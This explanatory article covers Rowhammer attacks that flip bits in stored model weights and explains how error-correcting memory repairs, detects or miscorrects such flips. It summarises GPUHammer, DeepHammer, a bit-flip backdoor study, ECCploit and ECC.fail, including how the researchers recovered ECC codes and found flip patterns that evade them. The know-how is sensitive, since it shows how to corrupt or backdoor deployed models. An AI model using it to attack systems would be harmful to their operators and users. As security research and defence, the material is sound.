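# Error-correcting memory and system-level defences against bit flips in model weights

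## How can hammering memory change a model's weights?

Rowhammer is a weakness of DRAM, the memory chips used as main memory in computers and as working memory on graphics processors (GPUs). Repeatedly opening one row of memory cells can change bits in neighbouring rows, even when the program doing it has no permission to write there. Researchers described the effect in 2014, after finding it in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, and within a year others had used it to take control of computers. Later work turned to neural networks, whose weights are the numbers a network learns in training and uses to compute its answers. These weights are stored in memory as ordinary bits while the model is in service.

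Most of the defences work in the memory system. Error-correcting codes (ECC) store check bits beside the data so that hardware can repair some errors. Other measures refresh at-risk cells early, count how often each row of memory is opened, or control which data are stored next to each other. Their effectiveness depends on how a flip occurs and how much harm one flip causes.

### Cells, rows and refresh

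A DRAM cell stores one bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor, and a transistor acts as a switch between the capacitor and a wire called the bitline. Cells are arranged in rows that typically hold kilobytes of data, and the cells in a row share a second wire, the wordline, which controls all their switches at once. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) describes how a row is opened, or activated. The memory controller sends an activate command, which switches on the wordline and connects every cell in the row to its bitline, and amplifiers on the bitlines then latch the row's contents. Reads and writes use that latched copy until another command closes the row. An activation opens the whole row even if the program accesses only one byte.

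Memory rows are grouped into banks, and each bank keeps one row open at a time. Requests that alternate between rows in the same bank therefore cause repeated activations. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) measured 2-kilobyte rows and about 64,000 rows per bank on the RTX A6000, an NVIDIA workstation GPU with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory.

Capacitors leak, so the controller also issues refresh commands at short intervals, each of which recharges some of the rows. Every row gets one refresh per refresh window, which is typically 64 milliseconds in DDR3 and DDR4 (two generations of CPU memory) and about 23 milliseconds on the A6000. A refresh reads a cell's value and writes it back at full strength. This restores a cell whose charge has drifted but not crossed the threshold between 0 and 1. If the charge has crossed the threshold, the refresh writes back the wrong value.

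### Why neighbouring cells flip

*RowHammer* (2019), a retrospective on the first five years of research, explains that hammering, or repeatedly toggling a wordline's voltage, makes some cells in nearby rows leak charge much faster than others. These cells lose their data if the next refresh comes too late.

Hammering can add electrons to a cell's capacitor as well as drain them, as *A Principled Architecture-Level Error Model* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) explains in its summary of the device physics. In modern chips, the wordline of the hammered row, called the aggressor row, runs past the cells of the neighbouring victim row in two different positions. For half of those cells, defects in the silicon near the wordline trap electrons while the aggressor row is open and release them after it closes, and some drift into the victim's capacitor. For the other half, the open wordline pulls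 electrons out of the capacitor, and not all of them return. Bits can therefore flip from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. The first cells to fail are the few with an especially efficient trap beside them, so flippable cells are rare and their positions differ from chip to chip.

A device's Rowhammer threshold is the smallest number of activations that flips a bit in it. In measurements collected by Lin and colleagues, the threshold fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type. Luo and colleagues note that it also varies within a single chip, from row to row and over time, and depends on the data in the hammered row and its neighbour and on the timing and sequence of accesses. Leaving a row open for long stretches, known as RowPress, also flips bits in neighbouring rows and takes far fewer activations. A defence set to a single threshold has to allow for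 both this variation and RowPress.

### Where a weight stays long enough

A trained model is stored as a file on disk. In *UMLoad*, Wang, Yang and Chen (2026) found the same loading path in four widely used frameworks, including PyTorch and vLLM. The loader maps the file into host memory, the DRAM attached to the CPU, and the operating system reads its contents into the page cache, a pool of recently used file data. The loader then reserves space in GPU memory and copies the weights there. However, NVIDIA's GPUDirect Storage can read a file straight into GPU memory on supported machines, and many laptops and small devices have one pool of DRAM that the CPU and GPU share.

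The GPU copy of the weights is the obvious target. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that a language-model service loads its weights once at startup, reads them on every pass through the network and never modifies them, sometimes over millions of requests. An attacker therefore has a very large number of refresh windows to try in, and any flip stays in place until someone reloads the model.

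The copy in host memory can also last. When a model runs on the CPU, the mapped file is the working copy, and the kernel can keep its pages in memory. *MemVanta* (2026), a CPU inference system, relies on this. *DeepServe* (2025) describes a serving platform that loads model files into the page cache before expected demand. A bit flip in the page cache leaves the file on disk intact, but it would pass into any GPU copy later loaded from the damaged page. Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020), in *DeepHammer*, attacked weights in the page cache. Their unprivileged process needed only a read-only mapping of the victim's weight file.

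### What one flipped bit does to a number

Many models store weights in 16-bit floating point (FP16). The format has one sign bit $s$, five exponent bits $e$ and ten mantissa bits $m$, and for ordinary values the number is

$$(-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-15} \times (1 + m/1024).$$

The weight 0.5 is $2^{-1}$, so its stored exponent is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, which is 30, and the weight becomes $2^{15}$, or 32,768. The top bit adds 16 to the exponent and so multiplies the weight by 65,536. Every weight of magnitude below 2 has a 0 in that position, and trained weights are mostly much smaller than 2. (Between 1 and 2 the flip produces infinity or an invalid number, which is no better.)

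An 8-bit integer format, by contrast, stores each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127, which is multiplied by a scaling factor that many weights share. The top bit counts for −128, so flipping it always moves the weight by 128 steps, about half of the range. With a scaling factor of 1/128, the weight 0.5 is stored as 64, and the flip turns it into −64, or −0.5.

| Format | Bit flipped | 0.5 becomes |
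|---|---|---|
| FP16 | top exponent bit | 32,768 |
| FP16 | lowest mantissa bit | about 0.5005 |
| 8-bit integer, scale 1/128 | top bit | −0.5 |
| 8-bit integer, scale 1/128 | lowest bit | about 0.508 |

A bit flip that changes a weight from 0.5 to −0.5 leaves it at a size the layer already handles. A flip that changes it to 32,768 makes it dominate every sum it enters, and the error carries into later layers. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, measured how common such damaging flips are in 19 image classifiers with 32-bit floating-point weights. They estimated that 40–50% of a model's parameters contain a bit whose flip alone reduces the model's accuracy by more than a tenth, and every model had at least one parameter whose flip reduced it by over 90%. The share is near half because the common ReLU function turns negative sums into zero, which removes most of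 the damage from huge negative weights. When the team replaced ReLU with a function that lets negative values through, the share in one small model rose to 99%. Storing weights at low precision cut the share from about 50% to 1–2% on a handwritten-digit task.

Integer formats do not remove the problem entirely, because the scaling factors need protection too. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) cites an experiment by Gongye and Fei in which the scaling factors of quantized layers were single points of failure.

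### GPUHammer

Hong and colleagues only simulated the damage to models, but Lin and colleagues produced it on a real GPU, in the first successful Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card. GPU memory is in some ways harder to attack than CPU memory. It takes about four times as long to respond to a request and has a shorter refresh window, so a direct translation of the CPU attacks could not activate rows fast enough. The team used the GPU's parallelism to activate them faster, and also bypassed logic inside the memory chips that appears to track hammered rows and refresh their neighbours.

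They tested three NVIDIA cards with ECC switched off: the A6000, a laptop RTX 3080 that also uses GDDR6, and a data-centre A100 with stacked HBM2e memory. They searched four banks on each card, taking about 30 hours per bank. On the A6000 they found eight flips, at least one in every bank and each in a different row. The lowest threshold for a flip was about 12,300 activations. They found no flips on the other two cards, but this is weak evidence of safety because they tested only one card of each kind. The team suggests that a higher threshold, different in-chip defences or error correction inside the A100's memory could each explain the result.

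In the second stage, the team attacked five standard image classifiers with FP16 weights. For each model they tried four of the flippable cells, with 50 attempts per cell, shifting the model in memory each time so that a different weight lay over the cell. Two of the cells lined up with the top exponent bit. With either of them, the worst of the 50 flips cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80% to below 0.1%, no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. The other two cells lined up with mantissa bits, and the worst flip only lowered ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 80.24%. For one of the damaging cells, eight attempts were enough to push the average loss across the five models past 99% of the original accuracy. With 32-bit weights, none of the flips fell on the top exponent bit, and the attack did little damage.

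NVIDIA confirmed the problem and recommended turning on ECC, which would have corrected all eight flips. Lin and colleagues found that ECC can slow inference on the A6000 by up to 10%. However, The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) describes a later attack that succeeds with ECC enabled.

### What the attacker needs

To carry out these attacks, someone must be able to run code on the machine that holds the model, but they don't need administrator rights. In a cloud, the attacker would be another customer on the same server or, for GPUHammer, on the same GPU, where users take turns running code while their data stay in memory. The attacker and victim must have data in the same memory bank. Lin and colleagues note that NVIDIA's option to partition a GPU's memory between users prevents this, as does its confidential-computing mode, which gives one customer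 the whole GPU.

The attacker also has to know something about the model, and how much depends on the number format. Yao and colleagues assume full knowledge of the weights, arguing that many services run public pre-trained models and that private ones can leak. GPUHammer needed far less knowledge because nearly half of all floating-point weights are vulnerable, so moving the model around in memory at random soon places one of them over a memory cell the attacker can flip. Blind single flips of this kind fail against 8-bit models, but full knowledge may not be necessary even there. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* presents an attack that uses neither the victim's weights nor those of a similar public model, and does not have to hit exact bits.

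Last, the chosen bit has to be stored in a cell that can flip in the right direction. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 0.05% of cells for CPU memory. The density on the A6000 was far lower, with eight flips across four banks that hold about half a gigabyte, or roughly one cell in 540 million. Scarcity gives less protection than these figures suggest, because the attacker can usually influence which physical memory holds the victim's data. At 0.05%, about one 4-kilobyte page in 2,000 has a flippable cell at any given position, which comes to about 130 of the 262,000 or so pages in a gigabyte.

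Unwanted flips also hinder the attacker. Yao and colleagues found that extra flips partly undid the damage from the chosen ones. Roy and colleagues wanted to plant a hidden backdoor that misclassifies only images carrying a trigger, and they accounted for every flip that a particular chip would produce. On three DDR4 chips, their backdoor worked close to 90% of the time, while accuracy on normal images stayed above 83%.

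### Random faults and chosen ones

Neural networks can tolerate a lot of random damage. Hong and colleagues cite an experiment in which random errors in 2,600 of an image classifier's 2.5 million parameters lowered its accuracy by no more than 5%. Yao and colleagues flipped 100 random bits in an 8-bit classifier, and its accuracy fell by less than 1%. When they instead calculated which bits most affected the model's error and flipped those, between 2 and 24 flips reduced each of their models to random guessing. The attack took minutes on real hardware.

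Language models appear no more resistant to bit flips. *BitFlipScope* (2025) reports that an attack named GenBFA used three flips to reduce the benchmark score of an 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B, an openly available model, from 67.3% to 0%. The attack's designers made these flips in software, not by hammering memory. *SBFA* (2025) reduces the number of flips to one, for both integer and floating-point weights.

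Engineers designed most ECC for random faults, such as particle strikes or failing cells, which hit bits regardless of what they represent. These faults are rare and scattered, and two seldom land in the same small block of data before the hardware can repair the first, so a code that corrects one wrong bit per block suits them. A Rowhammer attacker, however, can hammer the same rows as often as necessary and look for a block with several flippable cells.

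## What can an error-correcting code correct, detect and miss?

A memory controller with error correction divides data into fixed-size blocks and computes a few check bits for each block it writes. The data and check bits together form a code word. When the controller reads the block back, it tests whether the data and check bits still agree. If they don't, a circuit called the decoder either repairs the block or reports that it can't. An attacker who wants to change a weight unnoticed must therefore flip enough bits, in suitable positions, within one code word.

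*Bamboo ECC* (Kim, Sullivan and Erez, 2015) distinguishes four results of a memory error. The decoder may correct the error, detect it but be unable to repair it, make a wrong repair (a miscorrection), or miss it. An error that is detected but can't be repaired, called a detected uncorrectable error, usually stops the program or the machine. Miscorrected and missed errors both pass wrong data to the program, which is called silent data corruption.

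### Distance between code words

Error correction grew out of a problem with early computers. Hamming's *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (1950) describes two Bell Telephone Laboratories machines whose 8,900 relays failed two or three times a day. The machines could detect a failure but not repair it, so computations left running overnight often halted.

The simplest error-detecting code adds one check bit, chosen to make the number of 1s even. A single flip makes the number odd, which reveals an error but not its position. A second flip makes it even again, so the check detects neither.

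Hamming measured the strength of a code by distance. The Hamming distance between two strings of equal length is the number of positions in which they differ, and the minimum distance of a code, $d$, is the smallest distance between any two of its code words. Turning one code word into another takes at least $d$ flips, so any pattern of 1 to $d-1$ flips produces a string that is not a code word. A decoder that detects errors without correcting them will therefore detect all such patterns.

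To correct errors, the decoder replaces a damaged string with the nearest code word. Suppose $t$ bits have flipped. The string is now at distance $t$ from the original code word and at least $d-t$ from every other one. The original is certain to be the nearest if $t < d-t$, which means

$$t \le \left\lfloor \frac{d-1}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets stand for rounding down.

Correcting more flips leaves less distance for detection. A decoder for a code of distance $d$ can guarantee to correct up to $t$ flips and detect up to $s \ge t$ flips only if $t+s<d$. In Hamming's example, a code of distance 5 can correct two flips, correct one and detect three, or correct none and detect four. Many memory codes have distance 4 and use it to correct one flip and detect two, which is called SECDED (single error correction, double error detection). The same code would detect every three-flip pattern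 if the hardware corrected nothing, but then every stray flip would stop the machine.

### The parity-check matrix and the syndrome

Memory systems mostly use linear codes, in which every check is a parity check, which requires a chosen set of bits to contain an even number of 1s. A parity-check matrix $H$ records these sets, with one row for each check, one column for each bit of the code word, and a 1 wherever the check includes the bit.

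*ECC.fail* (Kamadan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of server memory, describes the standard decoding procedure. The decoder multiplies $H$ by the word it has read, $x$, using arithmetic in which $1+1=0$. The product, $Hx^T$, is the syndrome, which has one bit for each check. If every bit is 0, all the checks have passed. Otherwise the decoder uses the syndrome to work out a repair.

Suppose the memory held the code word $c$ and the flips are the 1s in a string $e$. The decoder reads $c+e$, and because $Hc^T=0$,

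$$H(c+e)^T = He^T.$$

The syndrome therefore depends only on which bits flipped, not on the data. It is the sum of the columns of $H$ at the flipped positions.

*Hamming Codes*, a chapter of university lecture notes, gives a small example in which eight-bit code words carry four bits of data. This is the (8,4) extended Hamming code. Its matrix has four rows and eight columns, one column for each bit. Numbered from 0 and read from top to bottom, the columns are:

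| Bit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column of $H$ | 0001 | 0011 | 0101 | 0111 | 1001 | 1011 | 1101 | 1111 |

The first three digits of each column are the bit's number in binary. The last digit is always 1, because the bottom row of the matrix checks the parity of the whole word. Bits 3, 5, 6 and 7 carry the data, and the other four are check bits.

The matrix also shows that the code has distance 4. Flips turn one code word into another only if their columns add up to zero modulo 2. No column is zero and no two are equal, so one or two flips aren't enough. Three flips aren't enough either, because their three 1s in the bottom row add up to 1.

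### From one flip to four

For the data 1100, the code word is 00111100, with bit 0 on the left. The table shows what happens as more bits in the code word flip.

| Bits flipped | Word read | Syndrome | Decoder's response | Data returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 00111100 | 0000 | accepts the word | 1100 |
| 5 | 00111000 | 1011 | flips bit 5 back | 1100 |
| 5, 6 | 00111010 | 0110 | reports an uncorrectable error | none |
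| 4, 5, 6 | 00110010 | 1111 | flips bit 7 | 1011 |
| 4, 5, 6, 7 | 00110011 | 0000 | accepts the word | 1011 |

With one flip, the syndrome equals column 5, so the decoder flips bit 5 back. With two flips, the last bit of the syndrome is 0, so the number of flips must be even, but the other bits are not all 0, so there is an error. Four pairs of flips would give this syndrome (0 and 3, 1 and 2, 4 and 7, 5 and 6). The decoder can't tell which pair occurred, so it reports an error.

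Three flips do more harm. Their syndrome, 1111, equals column 7, just as if only bit 7 had flipped. The decoder therefore flips bit 7, which was correct, and returns a valid code word with the wrong data. Any log would show one corrected error. If bit 7 also flips in memory, the result is the same wrong word, but every check passes and there is nothing to log.

In this small code, every three-flip pattern leads to a miscorrection, because each of the eight syndromes that end in 1 matches one of the eight columns. Four flips are less reliable for an attacker, because the decoder detects 56 of the 70 possible patterns. It misses the other 14 because they turn one code word into another.

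### Miscorrection in 72-bit words

Server memory has commonly used 72-bit code words, with 64 data bits and 8 check bits. In *Hybrid Hardware/Software Detection of Multi-Bit Upsets in Memory*, Thunig, Borchert and colleagues (2024) simulated every possible pattern of three to eight flips in a widely used SECDED code of this size, known as a Hsiao code. The decoder miscorrected 56.45% of three-flip patterns and detected the rest. It detected 99.18% of four-flip patterns and missed 0.82%. It also miscorrected about 56% of five-flip and seven-flip patterns, and missed fewer than 1% of six-flip and eight-flip patterns.

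These percentages follow from counting syndromes. Eight check bits give 256 possible syndromes, and in a Hsiao code an odd number of flips can produce only half of them. Of those 128, 72 (56.25%) equal a column of $H$ and so look like a single flip. An even number of flips produces one of the other 128 syndromes and goes undetected only if that syndrome is all zeros, which is 1 of the 128, or 0.78%.

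Three random flips in a word are thus more likely than not to get wrong data past SECDED, while four will nearly always cause a reported error. These averages apply better to accidental flips than to attacks, because an attacker who knows the code can choose words whose flippable cells form one of the harmful patterns.

Miscorrection also makes error logs harder to interpret, because the hardware reports a successful correction whether one bit flipped or three. Thunig and colleagues propose checking the program's data against a software checksum after each reported correction. In simulations of three-flip errors on seven small benchmark programs, this reduced silent corruption from miscorrections by 98.5% but increased the number of executed instructions by 29%.

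### How many check bits a code needs

The number of check bits sets a limit on how long a code word can be. Let a code word have $n$ bits in total, $r$ of them check bits, and suppose that the code is binary, linear and has distance 4. Hamming's argument is to delete one bit from every code word. Any two words still differ in at least three places, so the shorter code can correct one flip. It has $n-1$ bits and the same number of code words as before, which leaves it with $r-1$ check bits. Its syndrome needs a different value for each of the $n-1$ possible single flips, plus one for no error. There are $2^{r-1}$ values available, so

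$$(n-1)+1 \le 2^{r-1}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n \le 2^{r-1}.$$

For 64 bits of data, the code needs eight check bits. Seven would make a 71-bit word, but seven check bits allow a word of at most 64 bits. Eight make a 72-bit word, which is within their limit of 128. For 128 bits of data, eight check bits would make a 136-bit word, which exceeds that limit, so the code needs nine.

Longer words need fewer check bits relative to the data they protect. The overhead falls from 12.5% of the data with 64-bit blocks to about 7% with 128-bit blocks. Protection is weaker, however, because the decoder can still correct only one flip per word and each word covers more cells. For the same amount of data and the same scattering of flips, 137-bit words would contain two flips nearly twice as often as 72-bit words. A code with only eight check bits for 128 bits of data can still correct any single flip, but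 its distance can't exceed 3, so it will miscorrect some double flips.

### Codes that repair a whole chip

Natural faults often affect more than one bit. *XED* (Nair, Sridharan and Qureshi, 2016) uses failure rates from a field study of DRAM, in which only about half of the faults were single-bit. The rest affected a whole word, column, row, bank or more. One chip typically supplies several bits of each code word, so such a fault can damage more bits than SECDED can repair.

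A chipkill-class code can repair all the errors from one failed chip. One way to build such a code is to spread each chip's bits over several code words. Kim and colleagues describe a layout with four SECDED words side by side, in which each of a chip's four output bits belongs to a different word. If the chip fails, each word loses one bit, which its decoder can restore. The layout needs a 256-bit data channel, four times the usual width.

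Later designs treat a group of bits from one chip as a single symbol and measure distance in symbols instead of bits. The decoder can then repair a wrong symbol no matter how many of its bits flipped. Nair and colleagues explain that this takes two check symbols because the decoder has to find the faulty chip and restore its data. If something else identified the chip, one check symbol would be enough.

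Manufacturers publish little about their codes, but Kim and colleagues infer two layouts from the available documents. Sun and older AMD systems appear to have used 4-bit symbols, with 32 chips for data and four for check symbols. That code corrects one faulty chip and detects any two, but it needs a double-width channel, made by pairing two ordinary ones. When Fujitsu tested channel pairing on a system with eight memory modules, it slowed commercial applications by 6% and a memory-intensive benchmark by 43%. Newer AMD systems appear to combine two successive transfers from each chip into an 8-bit symbol. This layout needs only 16 data chips and two check chips, so it fits an ordinary 72-bit channel. It also corrects one faulty chip, but it isn't guaranteed to detect two.

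Chipkill-class codes work very well against natural faults. Field studies cited by Kim and colleagues found that the codes corrected 99.94% of errors, and that uncorrected errors were 42 times as common with single-bit correction. These results depend on the bad bits in a code word nearly always coming from the same chip.

Hammering disturbs cells in all the chips that supply a memory module's data together, because each access opens a row in every one of them. In AMD's newer layout, a code word has 144 bits, made up of one eight-bit symbol from each of 18 chips. If two flips fall at random in the word, the chance that both are in the same symbol is 7 in 143, or about 5%. In the other 95% of cases, two symbols are wrong, which is more than the code is guaranteed to handle.

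The code will still detect most two-chip errors. For a Reed–Solomon code of this size (the family of symbol codes that Kim and colleagues describe), about 6% of them (16 in 255) look exactly like an error in one of the 16 other chips. The decoder then overwrites that chip's correct data. AMD reduces this risk by comparing the code words within a cache line, the block of data a processor fetches at once. If their corrections point to different chips, the processor reports an uncorrectable error instead of accepting them. Intel's servers use a different code, in which Kamadan and colleagues caused this kind of miscorrection with just two bit flips.

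A code's guaranteed distance therefore doesn't determine how often it fails on errors too large for the guarantee to cover. Kim and colleagues point out that merging small code words into larger ones, with proportionally more check bits, leaves a smaller share of damaged strings close to a wrong code word. Their design, Bamboo ECC, uses larger words and arranges the symbols along the data pins, since many natural faults affect a single pin. It detects nearly all severe errors of the types seen in the field, but its decoder is slower and more complicated.

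### Where the check bits are stored

Servers and workstations usually store check bits in extra chips on the memory module, which is called sideband ECC. The connection to the processor has 72 lines instead of 64, and the eight extra lines carry the check bits alongside the data. Kamadan and colleagues note that this lets the controller check data in parallel with normal reads. The buyer pays for the extra chips and wiring, and the processor and motherboard must support them.

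Inline ECC, also called in-band ECC, works with ordinary memory. The controller reserves part of the memory for check bits, which leaves less for data. It also fetches and updates the check bits through the same connection as the data, and these extra accesses slow the system down. Kamadan and colleagues describe it as the approach used in low-end systems, where saving on hardware matters more.

With on-die ECC, each memory chip stores its own check bits and does its own decoding. Manufacturers add it because smaller cells are more often faulty, and correcting a few weak cells lets them sell chips they would otherwise discard. In the version Nair and colleagues describe, the chip protects every 64 bits of data with an 8-bit SECDED code. The chip sends out only the data, partly to stay compatible with existing memory standards and partly to avoid sending extra bits. The controller therefore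 receives no sign of a correction, and on-die ECC can't protect data on the way to the processor.

The memory controller could correct more faults if chips reported the errors their on-die ECC detects. Nair and colleagues simulated seven years of natural faults and found that SECDED on the module added almost no reliability when the chips already had on-die ECC. The chips had already corrected the single-bit faults, and SECDED couldn't repair the larger ones. In the team's alternative, XED, a chip sends a prearranged random value in place of its data whenever its own decoder detects an error. The controller can then locate the fault and rebuild the data using parity from a ninth chip. In the simulations, XED was 172 times as reliable as SECDED on the module. The study didn't model hammering, which can affect several chips at once and so undermine a scheme that rebuilds one chip from the others.

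Rowhammer can flip check bits in any of these locations, because they are also stored in DRAM cells. A flipped check bit counts towards the limit just like a flipped data bit. With inline ECC, the check bits may also be in a different row from the data they protect, with different neighbouring rows.

### Scrubbing

A decoder can find an error only when something reads the code word. Even if the processor receives a corrected copy, the wrong bit stays in memory until the controller writes the corrected word back. Before then, a second flip in the same word makes the error uncorrectable, and a third may cause a miscorrection.

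Scrubbing limits this build-up of errors. In patrol scrubbing, the controller reads every word of memory in the background and writes back any correction. In demand scrubbing, it writes back a correction when a program reads the affected word.

The benefit against random faults is easy to estimate. Suppose flips hit a given word at a low average rate $\lambda$, and the controller scrubs the word once every $T$ hours. The chance of two flips in one interval is about $(\lambda T)^2/2$. A longer period of $L$ hours contains $L/T$ such intervals, so the expected number of double errors is about

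$$\frac{L}{T}\cdot\frac{(\lambda T)^2}{2}=\frac{\lambda^2 T L}{2}.$$

Scrubbing twice as often halves the rate at which two temporary single-bit faults build up in the same word. In the field data that Nair and colleagues use, a chip has such a fault about once in 8,000 years, so two in the same word between daily scrubs would already be extraordinarily rare. Permanent single-bit faults are somewhat more common, and scrubbing can't repair a broken cell. A SECDED word that contains one may already be using its only correction on that cell, in which case the next flip causes an uncorrectable error.

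A Rowhammer attacker can cause several flips within one refresh window, a fraction of a second, whereas a patrol scrub usually takes hours to cover the memory. Scrubbing can stop an attacker from building a harmful pattern slowly, one flip at a time, but it is unlikely to correct one flip before the next when they occur so close together. The decoder can also find a lone flip when the weights are read. The GPU copy is read constantly, but a copy in the page cache may go unread for long periods, during which only patrol scrubbing would find a flip there.

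Scrubbing can also make a miscorrection permanent. In the eight-bit example, three flips led the decoder to return 00110011 instead of 00111100. If the controller writes that word back, memory holds a valid code word with the wrong data, and later reads pass every check.

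## How was ECC on server memory defeated?

Processor makers publish little about their error-correcting codes, so an attacker can at first only guess which bit flips will get past them, and a wrong guess usually crashes the machine. Many security researchers therefore expected that Rowhammer could do no more than crash servers with ECC. Two university teams showed that it could do more, first on servers with DDR3 memory and then on those with DDR4.

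### ECCploit and the first recovered codes

The first attack, called ECCploit, came from Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. In *Exploiting Correcting Codes* (2019), Cojocar, Razavi and colleagues described how they worked out the error-correcting codes of four AMD and Intel server processors. The work took a year, according to *ECCploit* (2018), a summary by VUSec, the university's security group.

The codes are linear, meaning that the check bits for any block of data are the sum of the check bits for its individual 1s, so the team needed only one measurement for each data bit. Some of the AMD code was in the processor's data sheet. For the rest, the team short-circuited data pins with syringe needles to cause known errors, or chilled memory modules and moved them to another machine before the contents faded. An attacker needs this physical access only once for each processor model, and can get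 it by buying the same model. The attack itself runs as an ordinary program on the victim's server.

The table shows two of the codes that Cojocar and colleagues recovered and the DDR4 code that Kamadan and colleagues recovered six years later. The last column gives the smallest number of bit flips that each code can fail to detect.

| Processor | Memory | Data bits per code word | Check bits | Fewest undetected flips |
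|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Opteron 6376 | DDR3 | 128 | 16 | 3 |
| Intel Xeon E3-1270 v3 | DDR3 | 64 | 8 | 4 |
| Intel Skylake and Cascade Lake servers | DDR4 | 512 | 64 | 4 |

On the AMD machine, three flips can defeat ECC only if one of them hits a check bit. If all the flips are in the data, the attacker needs four.

The older Intel machine was easier to attack than expected from its error-correcting code. Its Linux driver failed to set up error reporting, so the machine kept running after the decoder detected errors it couldn't correct. Two bit flips in suitable positions were then enough to pass wrong data to a program.

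### How corrected errors leaked through timing

An attacker who knows the code still has to find out which memory cells can flip, and ECC hides this by repairing single flips before the data reaches any program. Cojocar and colleagues found that the repair takes a measurable amount of time. On one machine, a read that needed correction took 563 times as long as a normal read. On another it took only about 1% longer, but they could still tell the two apart.

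Part of the delay comes from the hardware, which has to repair the data and write it back. Software can add a much longer delay, because the processor may interrupt the running program so the operating system or firmware can log the error. On one of the test machines, any user could also read the log.

The delay lets an attacker find weak cells one at a time while ECC keeps the machine running. Once the weak cells in a code word match a pattern that the decoder misses, the attacker can try to flip them all at once. Whether a cell flips depends partly on the data in neighbouring rows, which gives the attacker some control. Cojocar and colleagues also found that flips in the same code word did not interfere with one another.

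ECC made the search much slower. On the Intel machine, the team found 265 usable combinations of flips. This took six days when they timed reads of individual words, and eight weeks when they could time only whole rows. They estimated that finding as many without ECC would take at most a minute. Once the search was over, ECC made almost no difference to the attacks, which took seconds or minutes.

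The team used these combinations to repeat three earlier Rowhammer attacks, which targeted page tables (which decide what memory a program may access), cryptographic keys and the program that grants administrator rights in Linux. The last attack appears to have relied on the faulty driver, because it changed two bits in one byte. The Intel code would detect that change, so a correctly configured server should have stopped.

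Success also depended heavily on the memory. The team bought ECC modules with chips from four manufacturers, and only one manufacturer's chips produced harmful combinations of flips on both the AMD and Intel machines. On that module, 0.12% of the row combinations tested could defeat the AMD code, and 0.06% could defeat the Intel code with error reporting working. The team also applied the codes to a public database of flips from 14 desktop modules. Ten modules had rows that could defeat the AMD code, but only five had rows that could defeat the Intel code. On the worst module, 51% of rows could defeat the AMD code and 6% could defeat the Intel code.

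### ECC.fail and the move to DDR4

In ECC.fail, Kamadan and colleagues demonstrated the first complete Rowhammer attack on DDR4 servers with ECC at its default settings. The attack overcame two obstacles that had made these servers look like a harder target: their memory chips include target row refresh (TRR), which is meant to detect hammered rows and refresh their neighbours early, and their processors use different error-correcting codes.

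The researchers tested 30 server modules made by Hynix between 2017 and 2022. All 30 had bit flips on a test board that gave the researchers direct control of the memory. On an Intel server with ECC switched off, 24 had bit flips, most of them more than 100 in each 8-kilobyte row, a far higher density than in the GPU memory that GPUHammer attacked. The six modules without flips on the server share a different version of TRR. A module from 2022 did flip, so these six were not the newest.

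To recover the code, the team placed a second-hand logic analyser between a memory module and its socket and recorded the check bits as the processor wrote known data. The analyser cost about $3,000 with its accessories. Intel's code protects each 64-byte cache line, or 512 data bits, with 64 check bits. Its distance is only 4, the same as a SECDED code on a 64-bit word. A distance of 4 would need only 11 check bits for 512 data bits, so the other 53 presumably serve chip repair, which Intel advertises for these processors. In the team's tests, the controller repaired up to five flips in a single chip, but flips in two or more chips normally stopped the machine.

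Intel also scrambles data on its way to memory by combining it with a pseudorandom pattern. This reduces electrical noise on the memory bus but doesn't hide much from an attacker. The team found that the patterns stay the same after a restart and even on other machines.

### How two flips become four

Once they had the code, Kamadan and colleagues counted 1,186 sets of four bits that can flip in a line without the decoder detecting an error. Of these, 334 span two chips, 275 span three and 577 span four. Four suitable weak cells in one line are extremely rare. The team searched a gigabyte on each of the 24 modules and found about three usable sets in total.

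The 275 sets that lie in three chips offer an easier route. Each has two bits in one chip, A, and one bit in each of two others, B and C. Let $h$ stand for a bit's column in the parity-check matrix. Since flipping all four bits leaves every check satisfied, their columns add up to zero:

$$h_{A1}+h_{A2}+h_B+h_C=0.$$

In arithmetic where $1+1=0$, this is the same as

$$h_B+h_C=h_{A1}+h_{A2}.$$

Flipping only the bits in B and C therefore produces the same syndrome as flipping the two bits in A. A single faulty chip is more likely to occur naturally than simultaneous errors in two chips, so the decoder treats A as the faulty chip and inverts two of its correct bits. The line now has four wrong bits, two from hammering and two from the repair, but it is a valid code word, so later checks pass.

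In one example the team observed on the memory bus, hammering changed two bits in chips 1 and 3 from 0 to 1. The processor then received a line in which two bits from chip 13 had also changed, from 1 to 0. When the program wrote the line back to memory, all four changes became permanent.

At most 275 of the 165,600 possible pairs of flips in a 576-bit code word trigger this wrong repair, or about one in 600. Most other pairs would crash the server. But these modules had so many weak cells that usable pairs were still common. On 19 of the 24 modules, the team found an average of roughly 3,000 to 8,500 usable pairs per gigabyte, depending on the model. The other five, made in 2017 and early 2018, had about one or none.

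### From a visible flip to a forged signature

In ECC.fail, Kamadan and colleagues saw no sign of the long software delays that ECCploit had used, presumably because vendors had dealt with them. Timing still revealed corrected errors, however, because corrected reads took three to four times as long as normal ones. When the controller detects an error, it reads the same line three more times in case the fault was a passing disturbance on the bus, then corrects the data and writes it back.

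The team ran the attack ten times on an otherwise idle server with ECC and scrambling on. The attack took about 2.5 hours on average to produce a wrong value that a program could see, and the server never crashed. When the team repeated the test with a standard benchmark running in the background, the average rose to 10.4 hours and five of the ten runs crashed the server.

Each run of the attack also caused corrected errors, which both the motherboard's management system and the operating system logged. An administrator watching the logs would have had some warning, even during the runs that did not crash. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) likewise notes that searching for flips that bypass ECC triggers detectable errors.

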